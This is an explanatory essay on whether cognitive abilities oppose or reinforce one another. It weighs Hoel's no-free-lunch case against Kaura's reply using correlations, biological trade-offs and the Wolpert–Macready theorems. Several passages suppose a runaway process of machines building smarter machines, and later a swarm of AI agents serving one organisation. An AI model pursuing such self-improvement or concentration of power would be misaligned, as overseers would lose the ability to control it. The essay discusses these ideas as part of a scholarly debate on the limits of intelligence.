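# General intelligence: do cognitive abilities oppose one another or rise together?

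## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the capacity to do well at many kinds of cognitive task. Its limits depend partly on how cognitive abilities relate to one another. In a July 2017 essay, since updated on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued that forms of intelligence oppose one another. He claimed that adapting a brain or an artificial neural network to one sort of problem makes it worse at some other sort, so no mind can be superior at everything. The blogger Kaura replied in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that human abilities correlate positively, and that most areas of cognition do not conflict in principle and often support one another.

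If Hoel is right, a mind that far exceeds ours in every ability may be impossible, whereas Kaura's view implies that nothing known about cognition rules one out. Both could be right about the facts they start from, because those facts are of different kinds and don't refute each other. Hoel mostly describes what happens to a mind when it changes, while Kaura's correlations describe how people differ from one another.

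### Abilities, correlations and trade-offs

An ability is how well a mind or system performs on one kind of cognitive task, such as recalling a list of words. A faculty is the process that produces the performance, such as memory or attention, and one faculty can contribute to many abilities.

A correlation measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Say that five people take a memory test and a vocabulary test, both marked out of ten:

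| Person | Memory | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 3 |
| Eve | 5 | 5 |

The average on each test is 3. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each person's distance from the average on one test by their distance on the other, and add up the five products: 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. We then divide by 10, the total we would get if each person had the same score on both tests. The correlation is 0.8, which is high but still only a tendency. Ben, for example, has a better memory than Ada but a worse vocabulary.

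A trade-off is a relation in which improving one ability lowers another while something else, such as resources, stays fixed. In ecology, *Detecting context dependence in the expression of life history trade‐offs* starts from the premise that an animal acquires a limited amount of energy, so unless that amount changes, giving more to one trait leaves less for another. Suppose the five test-takers likewise have a fixed number of hours to study, and each point they gain in vocabulary means losing a point in memory. Ada could move from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3, and Eve from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6. Each person faces a strict trade-off, but the correlation between the two abilities across the five people is still 0.8, because Eve has ten points to divide and Ada has three.

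A negative correlation can also occur without a trade-off. *The Rate-Size Trade-Off Structures Intraspecific Variation in Daphnia ambigua Life History Parameters*, a study of water fleas, cites a case in oaks where growth and reproduction correlated negatively because climate was driving both. Establishing a trade-off requires finding the constraint that forces the choice.

Psychologists speak of a positive manifold when every test in a set correlates positively with every other across the people who took them. They summarise it with the general factor, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that captures what the tests share. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* distinguishes the common reading of *g*, as a real attribute of people that causes their results, from a reading of it as a consequence of the results, much like an average. Both readings fit the same correlations,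 so finding a general factor does not explain why abilities go together. It also does not mean that people are good at everything. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the name a misnomer for this reason, since *g* reflects correlations among human abilities and a species that was bad at most things could also have a general factor.

The last term, the performance frontier, is the set of ability profiles from which no ability can rise unless another falls. *Different but equal*, an article on ecological theory, describes a biological version. Physical and ecological constraints limit which combinations of traits are possible, and the edge of the possible region defines the trade-off. If nobody's memory and vocabulary scores could add up to more than ten, Eve would be on the frontier and the other four would be inside it, where more study could raise both scores. A reader commenting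 on The Intrinsic Perspective pointed out that such a frontier may well exist, but humans could be a long way from it.

### Three comparisons

People debating this question tend to mix three comparisons. The first compares many people, each tested once, to see whether those who are strong at one thing are also strong at another. The second compares a single mind with itself as it changes through practice, fatigue or a shift of effort. The third compares possible designs of mind, including designs that evolution never produced and nobody has built.

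Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, use a thought experiment to distinguish the first two. Two kinds of memory test correlate at 0.70 when 100 people take them on one occasion. Each person then takes the tests on 100 different days, which gives a separate correlation across days for each person. There is no strong reason to expect these 100 correlations to be close to 0.70, or even to each other, because scores can vary between people for different reasons than they vary from day to day. People differ in their genes, for example, but a person's genes don't change between Monday and Tuesday. The weather does change, but it is the same for everybody in town. A correlation across days, whether positive or negative, also doesn't establish whether there is a trade-off, since a burst of motivation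 can raise both scores and hide a real competition for time between them.

Biologists make similar distinctions. According to *A review on trade-offs at the warm and cold ends*, Stearns's book on life-history evolution listed trade-offs in how an individual divides its energy, trade-offs within a population where a change that helps one trait is genetically linked to a change that harms another, and trade-offs among whole lineages. The trade-offs among lineages correspond only loosely to the question about minds, because lineages have already evolved, while the argument over superhuman minds is about designs that have not.

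Strength and endurance show how much the choice of comparison matters. When we compare different people, the stronger ones tend to have more endurance. *Measuring physical fitness in the German National Cohort* reports a correlation of 0.35 in men and 0.46 in women between grip strength relative to body weight and maximal oxygen uptake, a standard measure of endurance fitness. Some of that correlation may arise because both measures are divided by body weight, which lowers heavy people's scores on both. Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality*, studied 611 male college decathletes and found that all ten events correlated positively with one another, so athletes who did better in one event tended to do better in the others.

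Within one athlete, training one ability can limit gains in another. *Compatibility of Concurrent Aerobic and Strength Training*, which pools earlier trials, found that adding endurance work to strength training reduced gains in explosive strength, and more so when both were done in the same session than when at least three hours separated them. It did not reduce gains in maximal strength or muscle size. But gains in maximal strength may be smaller in people who already train. *Stronger hearts, weaker leaps?*, a study of elite soccer players, cites a pooled analysis of 27 studies in which endurance work also reduced trained people's gains in maximal leg strength. The conflict within one person is therefore real but narrower than gym folklore suggests, and it mostly means a smaller gain rather than a loss.

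The opposition between abilities is clearest when comparing possible bodies. Walker and Caddigan note that as muscle fibres become more powerful, they become less resistant to fatigue, and vice versa. A limb geared for the greatest force also cannot have the greatest range of movement. Nobody expects one body to beat every other possible body at both the shot put and the marathon. Careau and Wilson (2017), in the data record for *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the 'world's greatest athletes'*, write that the mechanics of these trade-offs are clear, yet researchers rarely detect them and often find positive correlations instead. One possible explanation is that differences in overall quality between athletes mask the trade-offs within each athlete.

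### Four things that "opposed" can mean

Saying that abilities are opposed can amount to any of these:

1. The compensation claim: across minds, strength in one ability goes with weakness in others.
2. The strict opposition claim: any gain in one ability must lower some other ability.
3. The fixed-budget claim: with resources constant, gains in one ability cost another.
4. The no-universal-best claim: no single system can be the best at every task.

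Compensation is the folk belief that people who are strong in one ability tend to be weak in others, like the professor who can prove theorems but cannot find his keys. It is a claim about minds in general, so one person's abilities can neither establish nor refute it. Positive correlations between abilities across a large, ordinary sample of minds would refute it. They would not refute the fixed-budget claim, as the example of the five test-takers with fixed hours shows, or the no-universal-best claim.

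A contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) proposed a blunt version of strict opposition, the "iron law of intelligence", which says that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". One mind that beats another on every task in a set refutes this law for that set, as Cleo does by beating Ada on both tests. A defender can always answer that Cleo must be worse at something nobody tested, and no examination could prove otherwise over all conceivable tasks. But this answer makes the claim much less interesting, because if the loss can fall on tasks that nobody needs, strict opposition doesn't prevent a mind from exceeding ours at the tasks people care about.

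Positive correlations are also not enough to refute strict opposition when the set of tasks is large. Refuting it requires one mind to outperform another on every test, which becomes harder as tests are added. Strict opposition between just two abilities forces their correlation to be negative. But with a hundred abilities, two minds of similar overall quality will nearly always each do better on at least one test, even if all the tests correlate positively.

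Cleo's victory over Ada doesn't refute the fixed-budget claim, because Cleo may have had more hours. A refutation has to hold resources constant and show a gain in one ability without a loss in another, as when Ada discovers a better way to study and improves at both subjects in the same time. A defender can reply that Ada had been wasting hours, and that the claim was only ever about budgets already well spent. That reply is fair, but it means that anyone who uses the claim to set a limit on some mind must first show that the mind is near its frontier.

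Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the budget argument to its extreme. If a system divides finite energy *E* evenly among *n* tasks, each task gets *E*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows without limit. The arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if the number of tasks is unlimited and effort spent on one task doesn't help with the next. With a thousand tasks, or a million, *E*/*n* can still be ample. Much of the disagreement between Hoel and Kaura is about whether effort on one cognitive task helps with others.

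The remaining claim, that there is no universal best, is the hardest to refute and probably the least alarming. Refuting it would take a system that does at least as well as every possible rival on every task. Ecologists call the equivalent organism, one that selection has maximised in every trait at once, a Darwinian demon, and they do not expect to find one. Kaura accepts that nothing can optimise everything but denies that this limits how far a system could surpass people in the abilities that matter. That seems right, because a mind could lose to a pocket calculator at arithmetic and to a chess program at chess and still be far ahead of people, who already lose to both. Strict opposition between abilities implies that there is no universal best, but the lack of a universal best does not imply strict opposition, so proving the weaker claim is not enough to establish conclusions that depend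 on the stronger one.

### Very general and universal intelligence

The meaning of "general" shifts in the same way. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. As Hoel describes their measure, it adds up an agent's performance on every possible problem and gives simpler problems more weight. He thinks every human would score low on it, because most possible problems are like picking out the two pixels of matching colour on a television screen.

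In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, publicly called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", arguing that human intelligence is itself highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree around what it is learning, but argued that brains are general because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In a later paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, answered that people are general in neither sense, since their finite memory, time and attention limit them to a small fraction of the possible problems.

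They may be right about people, but the question of whether a mind could far exceed ours does not depend on either sense and needs a more modest one. A very general intelligence is a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks that matter in the world, even if it is mediocre at matching pixels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", where "of interest" excludes most possible problems.

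The concept of general intelligence has vague boundaries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define it as skill at using information to reach many different goals in many different settings. On this definition it is a matter of degree, and they argue that any way of weighting all the goals and settings into one score would be arbitrary. People will disagree about which tasks matter, and about what to call a system that outperforms them at nine tenths of those tasks and fails at the rest. But they can still distinguish that system from one that is best at every conceivable task. Goldfeder and colleagues think the field should give up generality as a goal and aim instead for an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do.

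## Hoel's case that forms of intelligence oppose one another

Hoel wrote his essay because he thought fear of superintelligent AI went far beyond the evidence. By superintelligence he means an entity that would make humans look like children or, at the extreme, ants. People fear a runaway process in which a machine slightly smarter than us builds one slightly smarter than itself, and so on, until the gap is enormous. Hoel argues that this process can't produce a superintelligence, because no mind can be superior at everything. He isn't persuaded by the science fiction author Ted Chiang's objection to the runaway process, which is that nobody with an IQ of 160 has managed to raise another person's IQ from 70 to 100, though that ought to be easier than building something smarter than oneself.

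### Two pictures of intelligence

In his essay published on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel sorts the debate into two frameworks, deistic and evolutionary. In the deistic framework, intelligence is a single variable, with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. His example is a scale in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that runs from mice to Einstein and beyond. He calls this framework "deistic" because it assumes that omniscience, or something humans couldn't distinguish from it, is possible. In the evolutionary framework, intelligence is adaptation to a small niche among all possible problems. Different intelligences coexist, like the plants, birds and insects on the "tangled bank" at the end of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Hoel thought AI already looked like this, with one system flying a plane and another filtering spam.

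Hoel was building on the writer Kevin Kelly. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which WIRED published in April 2017 as *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He knows of no scientific evidence for any ranking of a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but its mind is weaker than ours in other ways.

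All of this is consistent with one mind exceeding another. No single number captures a box's length, width and height, but a shipping container is bigger than a shoebox in all three. The squirrel shows that humans aren't the best at everything, which fits the claim that no mind is. It would support the claim that strength in one ability comes with weakness in others only if that pattern held across animals generally, and not just in an animal that Kelly picked for its spectacular talent.

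Kelly also makes a much bolder prediction. He expects AI systems to exceed people in many dimensions, but thinks "no one entity will do all we do better". This is bolder because the AI would only have to outperform humans, not every possible specialist. He supports it with an engineering maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension and designers can only make trade-offs, so he expects an all-purpose mind to resemble a Swiss Army knife. The maxim is sound if it means that a general tool performs worse than specialised tools of the same weight and cost. But a general tool can still outperform something poorly suited to the task, and it isn't obvious that humans are the specialised tools in this comparison.

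One item on Kelly's own list of possible minds counts against his argument. He writes that the easiest AI mind to imagine is one like a human mind but faster. Such a mind would match us at every task and beat us at every task with a deadline, without having given up any ability. It might use more energy, and Kelly argues elsewhere in the essay that imitating human thought in silicon would be too expensive, but that is an argument about price and doesn't show that gaining one ability weakens another. He concedes at the end that he could be wrong and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity is greater than zero.

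### From a theorem to a principle

Hoel supports the evolutionary framework with Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, which show that any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by its performance on another. He accepts the theorems as true but doesn't want to rely on the mathematics, because it covers all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are to occur. He therefore treats the theorems as one concrete example of a broader no-free-lunch principle that holds across evolution, learning, engineering and intelligence. On this principle, adapting a system to one task means "implicitly handicapping it" at another.

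The theorems can't establish this strict opposition claim for the actual world, because Hoel sets their assumptions aside there. It's fair to generalise from a theorem to a conjecture, but the theorem's proof doesn't prove the conjecture, so the principle needs support from examples.

Hoel thinks the principle is more likely to hold the more changeable the environment is and the more evenly likelihood is spread over diverse environments. This makes sense, since a perfectly even spread over all environments would bring back the setting of the theorems. It also makes the principle a matter of degree, and leaves open how strongly it applies to the problems that people and machines really face.

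The answer depends on what those problems have in common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which responds to an AI researcher who had also invoked the theorems, observes that human brains work much better than those of other primates in an extremely broad set of environments, including many that natural selection never optimised them for. People can function on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth that learning from past experience still works there. We would do badly in a universe where the future had no describable relation to the past, but so far we have not lived in one. Environments as different as a savannah and a lunar crater can therefore reward the same abilities. Hoel's condition measures how diverse the environments are but not how much structure they share, which seems to matter at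 least as much.

### The organism that fits everywhere

Hoel's main argument for the principle is an analogy with a superorganism, a creature fitter in every environment than the fittest organism already living there. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria in deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal famous for surviving almost anything), reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such a creature but not build it. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligence, and that no single brain or network can play perfect Go, spot two matching pixels in the noise of a television screen, tell a funny story, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and plan world domination.

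The superorganism is probably impossible, since it would have to beat every specialist at its own speciality. It follows that nothing can be best at everything. But a very general intelligence doesn't have to beat every specialist. Its biological equivalent would be one species that outdoes another in most of the places where both could live, and the superorganism's impossibility doesn't make that impossible, or even surprising.

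Hoel then moves from fitness in all environments to fitness in any one of them. He writes that increasing an organism's fitness in one environment probably "necessarily decreases" its fitness in others, and that a helpful mutation will often, perhaps always, have this effect. The difference between "often" and "always" matters a great deal. Suppose that nine in ten mutations that help bacteria in the cold harm them in the heat. A population that has to live through both will tend to keep the mutations that do no harm and lose the rest, so over many generations it can improve in both. It couldn't do so if every mutation that helped in one environment did harm in the other.

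Hoel gives no measurements, but biologists can test whether adapting to one environment makes organisms worse suited to others. They let bacteria evolve for many generations in one environment, then compare them with their ancestors in another. The evolved bacteria often do worse than their ancestors in the second environment, but some populations adapt without any measurable loss there. This is evidence against the claim that adaptation always brings a loss elsewhere, although those populations might do worse in an environment that nobody tested.

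Even a measured loss need not be a trade-off. Bacteria that live on one sugar for thousands of generations may lose the ability to digest another because natural selection no longer removes mutations that damage the unused genes. They didn't have to lose that ability to get better at digesting the first sugar. Similarly, a person who moves to Germany may forget her French because she stops using it, even if learning German didn't require her to forget it.

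Hoel thinks the principle also explains why evolution never ends. On his account, any gain is local, the environment keeps changing, and no organism reaches a final peak. In what is evidently his own reply in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective, he extends this to minds, arguing that intelligence, like fitness, has no highest point, partly because of feedback effects. But fitness is success relative to current circumstances, including other organisms, so an ability can keep rising even when the contest has no end. When foxes get faster, rabbits come under pressure to get faster too, and after many generations both can be much quicker without either having gained on the other. One critic in the same comments thought it quite likely that there is no optimal intelligence, only a large class of comparable ones with different strengths, all far above ours.

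In *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura tests the analogy against human civilisation. Kaura admits that individual humans are pretty useless, but points out that together they have conquered almost every interesting location on Earth and use resources that no other animal can. Tardigrades may survive disasters that would wipe us out, but we can clear them from a square kilometre if we want to, and they can't do the same to us.

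This doesn't produce Hoel's superorganism. Humans still reproduce more slowly than bacteria and die at temperatures where vent microbes thrive, so by his standard some specialist beats us nearly everywhere. The example damages his case because it shows that his standard tells us little about power. A species can fail the superorganism test in almost every environment and still get its way in most of them, and people worry about superintelligence because it could get its way.

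Hoel could answer that civilisation isn't one organism or one mind but billions of people, many of them specialists who rely on one another, which looks rather like a tangled bank. There is something to this, though the tardigrades fare about the same whether one mind or a billion cleared the square kilometre. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* grants that humans in societies and organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, but notes that institutions have blind spots too, and asks whether these reflect a more universal difficulty in making intelligence general. Kaura draws the opposite lesson from the same weaknesses. People coordinate through vague language, and each brain mostly repeats processes that other brains already run, so a system with better connections and less duplication could go much further. Looking at civilisation alone can't settle this,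 since it shows only that a badly integrated collective can get this far.

### From organisms to minds

Turning from organisms to minds, Hoel first draws on his PhD work on integrated information theory, which looked for mathematical ways to tell when a system breaks down into subsystems. He reports that big integrated systems are hard to make, especially ones that perform multiple functions, and posits that no constructible one can perform all functions perfectly. The difficulty is real, and it would support the fixed-budget claim if the resources used to integrate a mind were no longer available for its abilities. The conclusion about perfection restates the no-universal-best claim. It implies that a system that does a thousand things very well would be hard to build, not that it would be impossible.

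Neural networks trained on one task have great difficulty performing well on another, and Hoel also calls this "implicit proof" of his principle. But the difficulty shows only that learning one task doesn't help with the other, not that it does harm. A network that learns to recognise cats can't play Go afterwards, but it couldn't play Go before either. To show opposition, we would need a network that already plays Go and gets worse at it as it learns to recognise cats. This kind of interference can happen in networks, and it is better evidence for Hoel's principle than the difficulty he cites.

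His example from AI comes from a talk in New York by Julian Togelius, a researcher who builds programs that play computer games. Togelius showed how different controllers, which Hoel describes as simple AIs, performed across a range of games. These results are at least measurements, and they show that none of the controllers did well across the full selection, even though the games weren't very different from one another.

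Scores alone don't show why a controller fails to do well at every game. If one controller scores 9, 8 and 2 out of ten on three games, and another scores 5, 4 and 3, neither is good at all three. Perhaps whatever makes the first controller good at the first two games makes it bad at the third, or perhaps the third game is just hard and nobody had worked out how to play it. The scores would be the same either way. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to improve a controller at the first game and check whether it got worse at the third.

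Hoel's last argument is that a generalist who did okay across a broad range of problems would lose to specialists willing to sacrifice some abilities to maximise others. This depends on the fixed-budget claim, since the sacrifice is worthwhile only if it frees resources for something else. Suppose two specialists and a generalist each have 20 units of resources to divide between two abilities. Each specialist puts 18 into a different ability and 2 into the other, while the generalist puts 10 into each. The generalist loses to one of the specialists at each task, but if a human has 5 units in each ability, the generalist has twice the human's resources for both. Specialists may therefore be hired ahead of the generalist, but the generalist can still surpass humans.

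The "iron law of intelligence" comes from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, whose account supports Hoel less than it first seems to. *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) applies the law to individual programs within a mind. He thinks evolution built human intelligence by bundling many "idiot savants", each gifted in its own domain, such as spatial relations or emotional expressions, and hopeless outside it. As the bundle grows, the region where at least one program is brilliant expands, while the region where they are all stupid shrinks, though it never disappears. On this account, the law holds for each program but not for the whole mind, which can add a program for reading faces and keep its ability to judge distances.

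Bundling programs creates problems, which Tooby describes more specifically than Hoel does. The mind has to work out which program suits each problem, or it will combine the programs' weaknesses along with their strengths. Programs that store information in different forms need translation between them. Some programs also have to be able to override others, which can go badly, as it did for Tooby halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep climbing. He concludes that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. This law constrains how a general intelligence can be built, but he does not conclude that humans are near the limit of how good one can get, because he thinks evolution has tried only a tiny subset of the possible programs.

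In replies on The Intrinsic Perspective that appear to be his, Hoel argues that no single tool can do what specialised tools can do. He considers bundling a fantasist's answer, like strapping a corkscrew to a sledgehammer and adding more tools until the result can do everything. He doubts that moving from metal to software avoids the fallacy.

His critic replied that strapping tools together is a problem because their weight and cost add up, and that a computer works differently. Before a computer runs a chess program, none of its circuits are specific to chess. A key-copying machine can likewise copy a vast number of different keys without containing a separate machine for each. The critic is more convincing about stored programs. A chess program on a disk takes up space but barely slows a spreadsheet, unlike a corkscrew strapped to a sledgehammer, which makes the hammer harder to swing.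 The comparison is less clear for a neural network, where many skills may share the same connections and changing them for one skill can disturb another.

### Contradictions, tissue and switching

Kaura was answering an earlier version of the essay and attributes to it two further arguments that are not in the current text. In one, Hoel compared aspects of cognition to sliders that move one another, mostly in opposite directions, so that becoming more attentive might impair your memory. In the other, he pointed to savants who excel at some mental pursuits and are dysfunctional in others. The slider comparison would support strict opposition between many pairs of abilities, though "mostly" allows for some pairs that rise together. The savants suggest compensation, at least in unusual people.

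Kaura replies that these abilities correlate positively among most humans, and that savant-like imbalances appear only at the extremes. This is a good answer to the argument about savants, but it doesn't address the one about sliders, which concerns changes within one person. For that, Kaura argues that there is no conceptual contradiction between most areas of cognition, and that they often seem to rely on each other.

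Two abilities contradict each other if having one means lacking the other. For example, nobody can answer every question instantly and also double-check every answer before giving it. Remembering well doesn't by definition mean attending badly, so if memory and attention conflict, the conflict must come from how a particular mind works or from the resources it has. Strict opposition is therefore not a necessary truth about all minds. The fixed-budget claim could still be true, because abilities can trade off without contradicting each other, as power and endurance do in muscle fibres.

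Kaura attributes most of the constraints on human cognition to evolved tissue. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through a birth canal. Smaller and more densely packed neurons seem to help with complex information, but human cortical neurons are already close to the size at which their ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical signals, start to open at random and make them misfire. Connections between distant association areas use a lot of resources and carry signals slowly. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* similarly argues that adding neurons or speeding up their communication would soon run into physical limits, which come from the noisy chemistry neurons use to communicate.

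None of these biological handicaps limits algorithms, and machines aren't constrained by birth. But machines also have limited resources. Computers need energy, and the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that "information, noise and energy are inextricably linked". Kaura accepts that silicon will eventually run into trade-offs but expects them to come well above the human level. The biological handicaps make this plausible, but knowing why brains fall short doesn't tell us how far above the human level the next limit is.

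Kelly counters that thinking can't be neatly separated from the material that does it. Any computer can in principle run any computation given unlimited time and memory, but real minds have limited amounts of both, so a mind made of different matter will not think the same way at the same speed. Kaura accepts that silicon may never do human-style reasoning efficiently. But a machine can predict and influence the world without doing so the way humans do, just as an aeroplane, in Kelly's own example, flies without flapping its wings.

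Kaura adds that evolution did not optimize for the abilities in question. Humans survived and reproduced in groups, where being likeable could help more than reasoning well, and where people could freeload on others' intelligence. If so, trade-offs would work in a machine's favor, because its designer could give up some social instincts it has no use for and put the resources into something else.

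This matters because Hoel's conclusion holds only if humans are close to the performance frontier. Kaura reads both Hoel and Kelly as believing that humans already balance the relevant abilities very well. Kelly at least raises the possibility, asking what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence "is not us". The question is fair, but a lack of evidence for a higher limit doesn't show that we are at the limit. Hoel's current essay doesn't place humans near the frontier. In the comments he agrees with a reader that the abilities evolution selected us for aren't the most useful ones in the modern world, which makes it harder to see why we would be near the frontier.

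Finally, Kaura argues that some trade-offs can be temporary. People already choose among mental strategies to suit the task, but we have poor control over them. If a better memory interferes with creativity, a person can't weaken her memory for an afternoon of creative work and then restore it. An artificial system might be able to. It would still face the trade-off at each moment, but it could favor the ability each task needs, so over a week of varied tasks it would appear good at both.

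A system that switches between methods has to store all of them, spend time changing over and recognise which one a problem calls for, which is the difficulty Tooby identified with his idiot savants. Switching also fails when a problem demands two methods at once, such as writing a novel that is inventive on every page and consistent with everything on the pages before. Kaura admits that the control needed for switching would be complex and hard to build. Even so, having to set an ability aside temporarily is much less of a limitation than having to give it up.

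### How Hoel's position has changed

Hoel has revised the essay more than once. The blog Club Troppo's *Why AI isn't coming for us any time soon* was already quoting its deistic and evolutionary passages in May 2022. In a later note at the end of the essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel stands by the no-free-lunch principle and still thinks true superintelligence is impossible. But he concedes that individual agents now do very well across multiple tasks, without the switching between modules that he had described. He expects to see human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, though he doubts it will have the genie-like properties that Bostrom and others imagine. The current text doesn't describe switching between modules, so he presumably cut that passage, perhaps along with the sliders and the savants.

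The concession weakens Hoel's argument more than he suggests in the note. His evidence that the principle applies to artificial minds was Togelius's controllers and the difficulty of transferring skills between tasks, and both were observations about what AI could not yet do. Without them, he has only the analogy with evolution, which supports the weaker claim that nothing is best at everything.

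In the comments, Hoel distinguishes superhuman intelligence from superintelligence, and rules out only superintelligence. He considers Einstein superhuman compared with many people who have lived, whereas he describes a superintelligence as effectively an omniscient genie that improves itself forever. He allows that the difference may look slim from our perspective but insists that its consequences are massive. Another commenter replied that an AI with superhuman ability that works around the clock and processes a million times more information than any group of people would still be a serious threat. With this distinction, Hoel's principle no longer excludes a very general intelligence, and he and Kaura disagree much less than it first appeared.

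By September 2026, Hoel was treating superintelligence as a real danger. In *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment*, Hoel (2026) says that he got "several critically important things wrong about AI" and calls on voters and their representatives to take control from the companies running dangerous experiments. The mistakes he describes are mainly about scaling. He had doubted that models would keep getting smarter, and each time his doubts lasted only until someone introduced another way to scale the models. He doesn't say there whether he still thinks that forms of intelligence oppose one another.

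Hoel's remaining doubts preserve part of his earlier view. He finds it suspicious that the first blatantly superhuman progress came in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers, and he thinks taste and truly novel ideas may prove harder to replicate. Abilities would then be uneven, as the evolutionary framework predicts. But he attributes the lag in taste to the difficulty of verifying it, so on his account a system could gain taste without giving up mathematics. He also worries that a company could spend a hundred million dollars on computing to find a way to make taste verifiable too.

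The swarm alarms Hoel most. This is a huge number of AI agents working together for the equivalent of a million years of thinking time. He pictures a million parrots in a locked room, organised into a bureaucracy of generals, graders and sub-parrots, with access to powerful tools. He still suspects that each parrot does not think very well. In 2017 he had expected the specialists on the tangled bank to keep any one intelligence from taking over, but in a swarm the specialists might all work for the same person or organisation.

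## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hoel named his principle after a mathematical result about searching. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) asked whether one search method can be better than another when nobody knows anything about the problem. In their setting, a problem is a finite set of points, each with a hidden value. For example, each point might be a mixture of chemicals, and its value the share of patients it cures. An algorithm picks each new point to check based on the points it has already checked and their values.

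The main theorem compares two search algorithms that have checked the same number of points. If every possible way of assigning values to points is counted equally, the two algorithms are equally likely to produce any given sequence of values, so they perform equally well on average by any measure based on those values. When the aim is to find the highest value, an algorithm that always moves uphill, one that always moves downhill and one that checks points at random all do equally well on average. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse than random search, on average, across the rest.

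The theorem assumes finitely many points and possible values, which is true of any search on a digital computer. It also assumes that no algorithm checks the same point twice and that every possible problem counts equally.

### An example with two points

Suppose there are only two points, and each has the value 0 or 1. Algorithm A checks point 1 first, and algorithm B checks point 2 first. Both are looking for a 1.

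| Value at point 1 | Value at point 2 | A succeeds at first try | B succeeds at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

Each algorithm succeeds in two cases out of four. Switching from A to B adds a success in the second row but loses the one in the third, so over this set of problems, doing better in one case does mean doing worse in another.

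Now suppose that values in the actual world never decrease from point 1 to point 2. Then the third row can't occur, which leaves 00, 01 and 11. B succeeds in two of these three cases and A in only one. B also never does worse than A, because the only case in which it would lose is the one that can't occur.

The algorithms no longer perform equally on average because the value at one point now gives information about the value at the other. Across all four problems, finding a 0 at point 1 leaves a 0 and a 1 equally likely at point 2. When only the non-decreasing problems are included, a 1 at point 1 guarantees a 1 at point 2, so an algorithm can do better by starting at point 2, where a 1 is more likely.

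Not every restriction has this effect. If the world contained only 01 and 10, A and B would each succeed in one case out of two. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which Igel and Toussaint had proved earlier. All algorithms perform equally, on every measure of success, if and only if rearranging a problem's values among its points never changes the problem's probability. If this held for landscapes, the Alps would be no more likely than the same square metres shuffled at random. Real landscapes don't meet the condition, because the ground a metre away is usually at about the same height.

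The theorem also depends on the rule against checking a point twice. A forgetful algorithm might check point 1, forget, and check it again. After two checks, A and B have each found a 1 in three of the four possible problems, but the forgetful algorithm has found one in only two. A memory would help it in one problem and hurt it in none. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that remembering makes such algorithms more efficient, but they count only distinct checks, which removes this difference from the comparison. They also ignore running time. A mind that searches as we do but faster, or that repeats less work because it forgets less, would therefore exceed us in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

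### Structure has to be known

Wolpert and Macready didn't think that real problems are spread evenly over all the possibilities. They warned that structure doesn't help someone who doesn't know what it is. If values never increased from point 1 to point 2, A would succeed in two cases out of three and B in one. Someone who doesn't know whether values tend to rise or fall has no reason to choose B over A. Wolpert and Macready note that similar theorems hold when we average over all the ways a world could be structured, instead of over individual problems.

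*No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian's later introduction to the 1997 paper, suggests that many papers would go unpublished if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorems. It is worth asking anyone who claims to have a universal algorithm for the same explanation. Brains and trained networks can get around the theorems because evolution and learning happen inside the world whose structure they need to match. This explanation is incomplete, since learning works only if the future resembles the past, and as Hume pointed out, we can't establish that from experience without arguing in a circle. But if the future stopped resembling the past, people and machines would both fail, so this gap is no reason to think that machines can't exceed people.

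François Chollet relied on the theorem much more heavily in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that we know this "for a fact" because no algorithm can outperform chance across all possible problems. In a reply published by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who considered it trivial that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems, and thought that citing this to show anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

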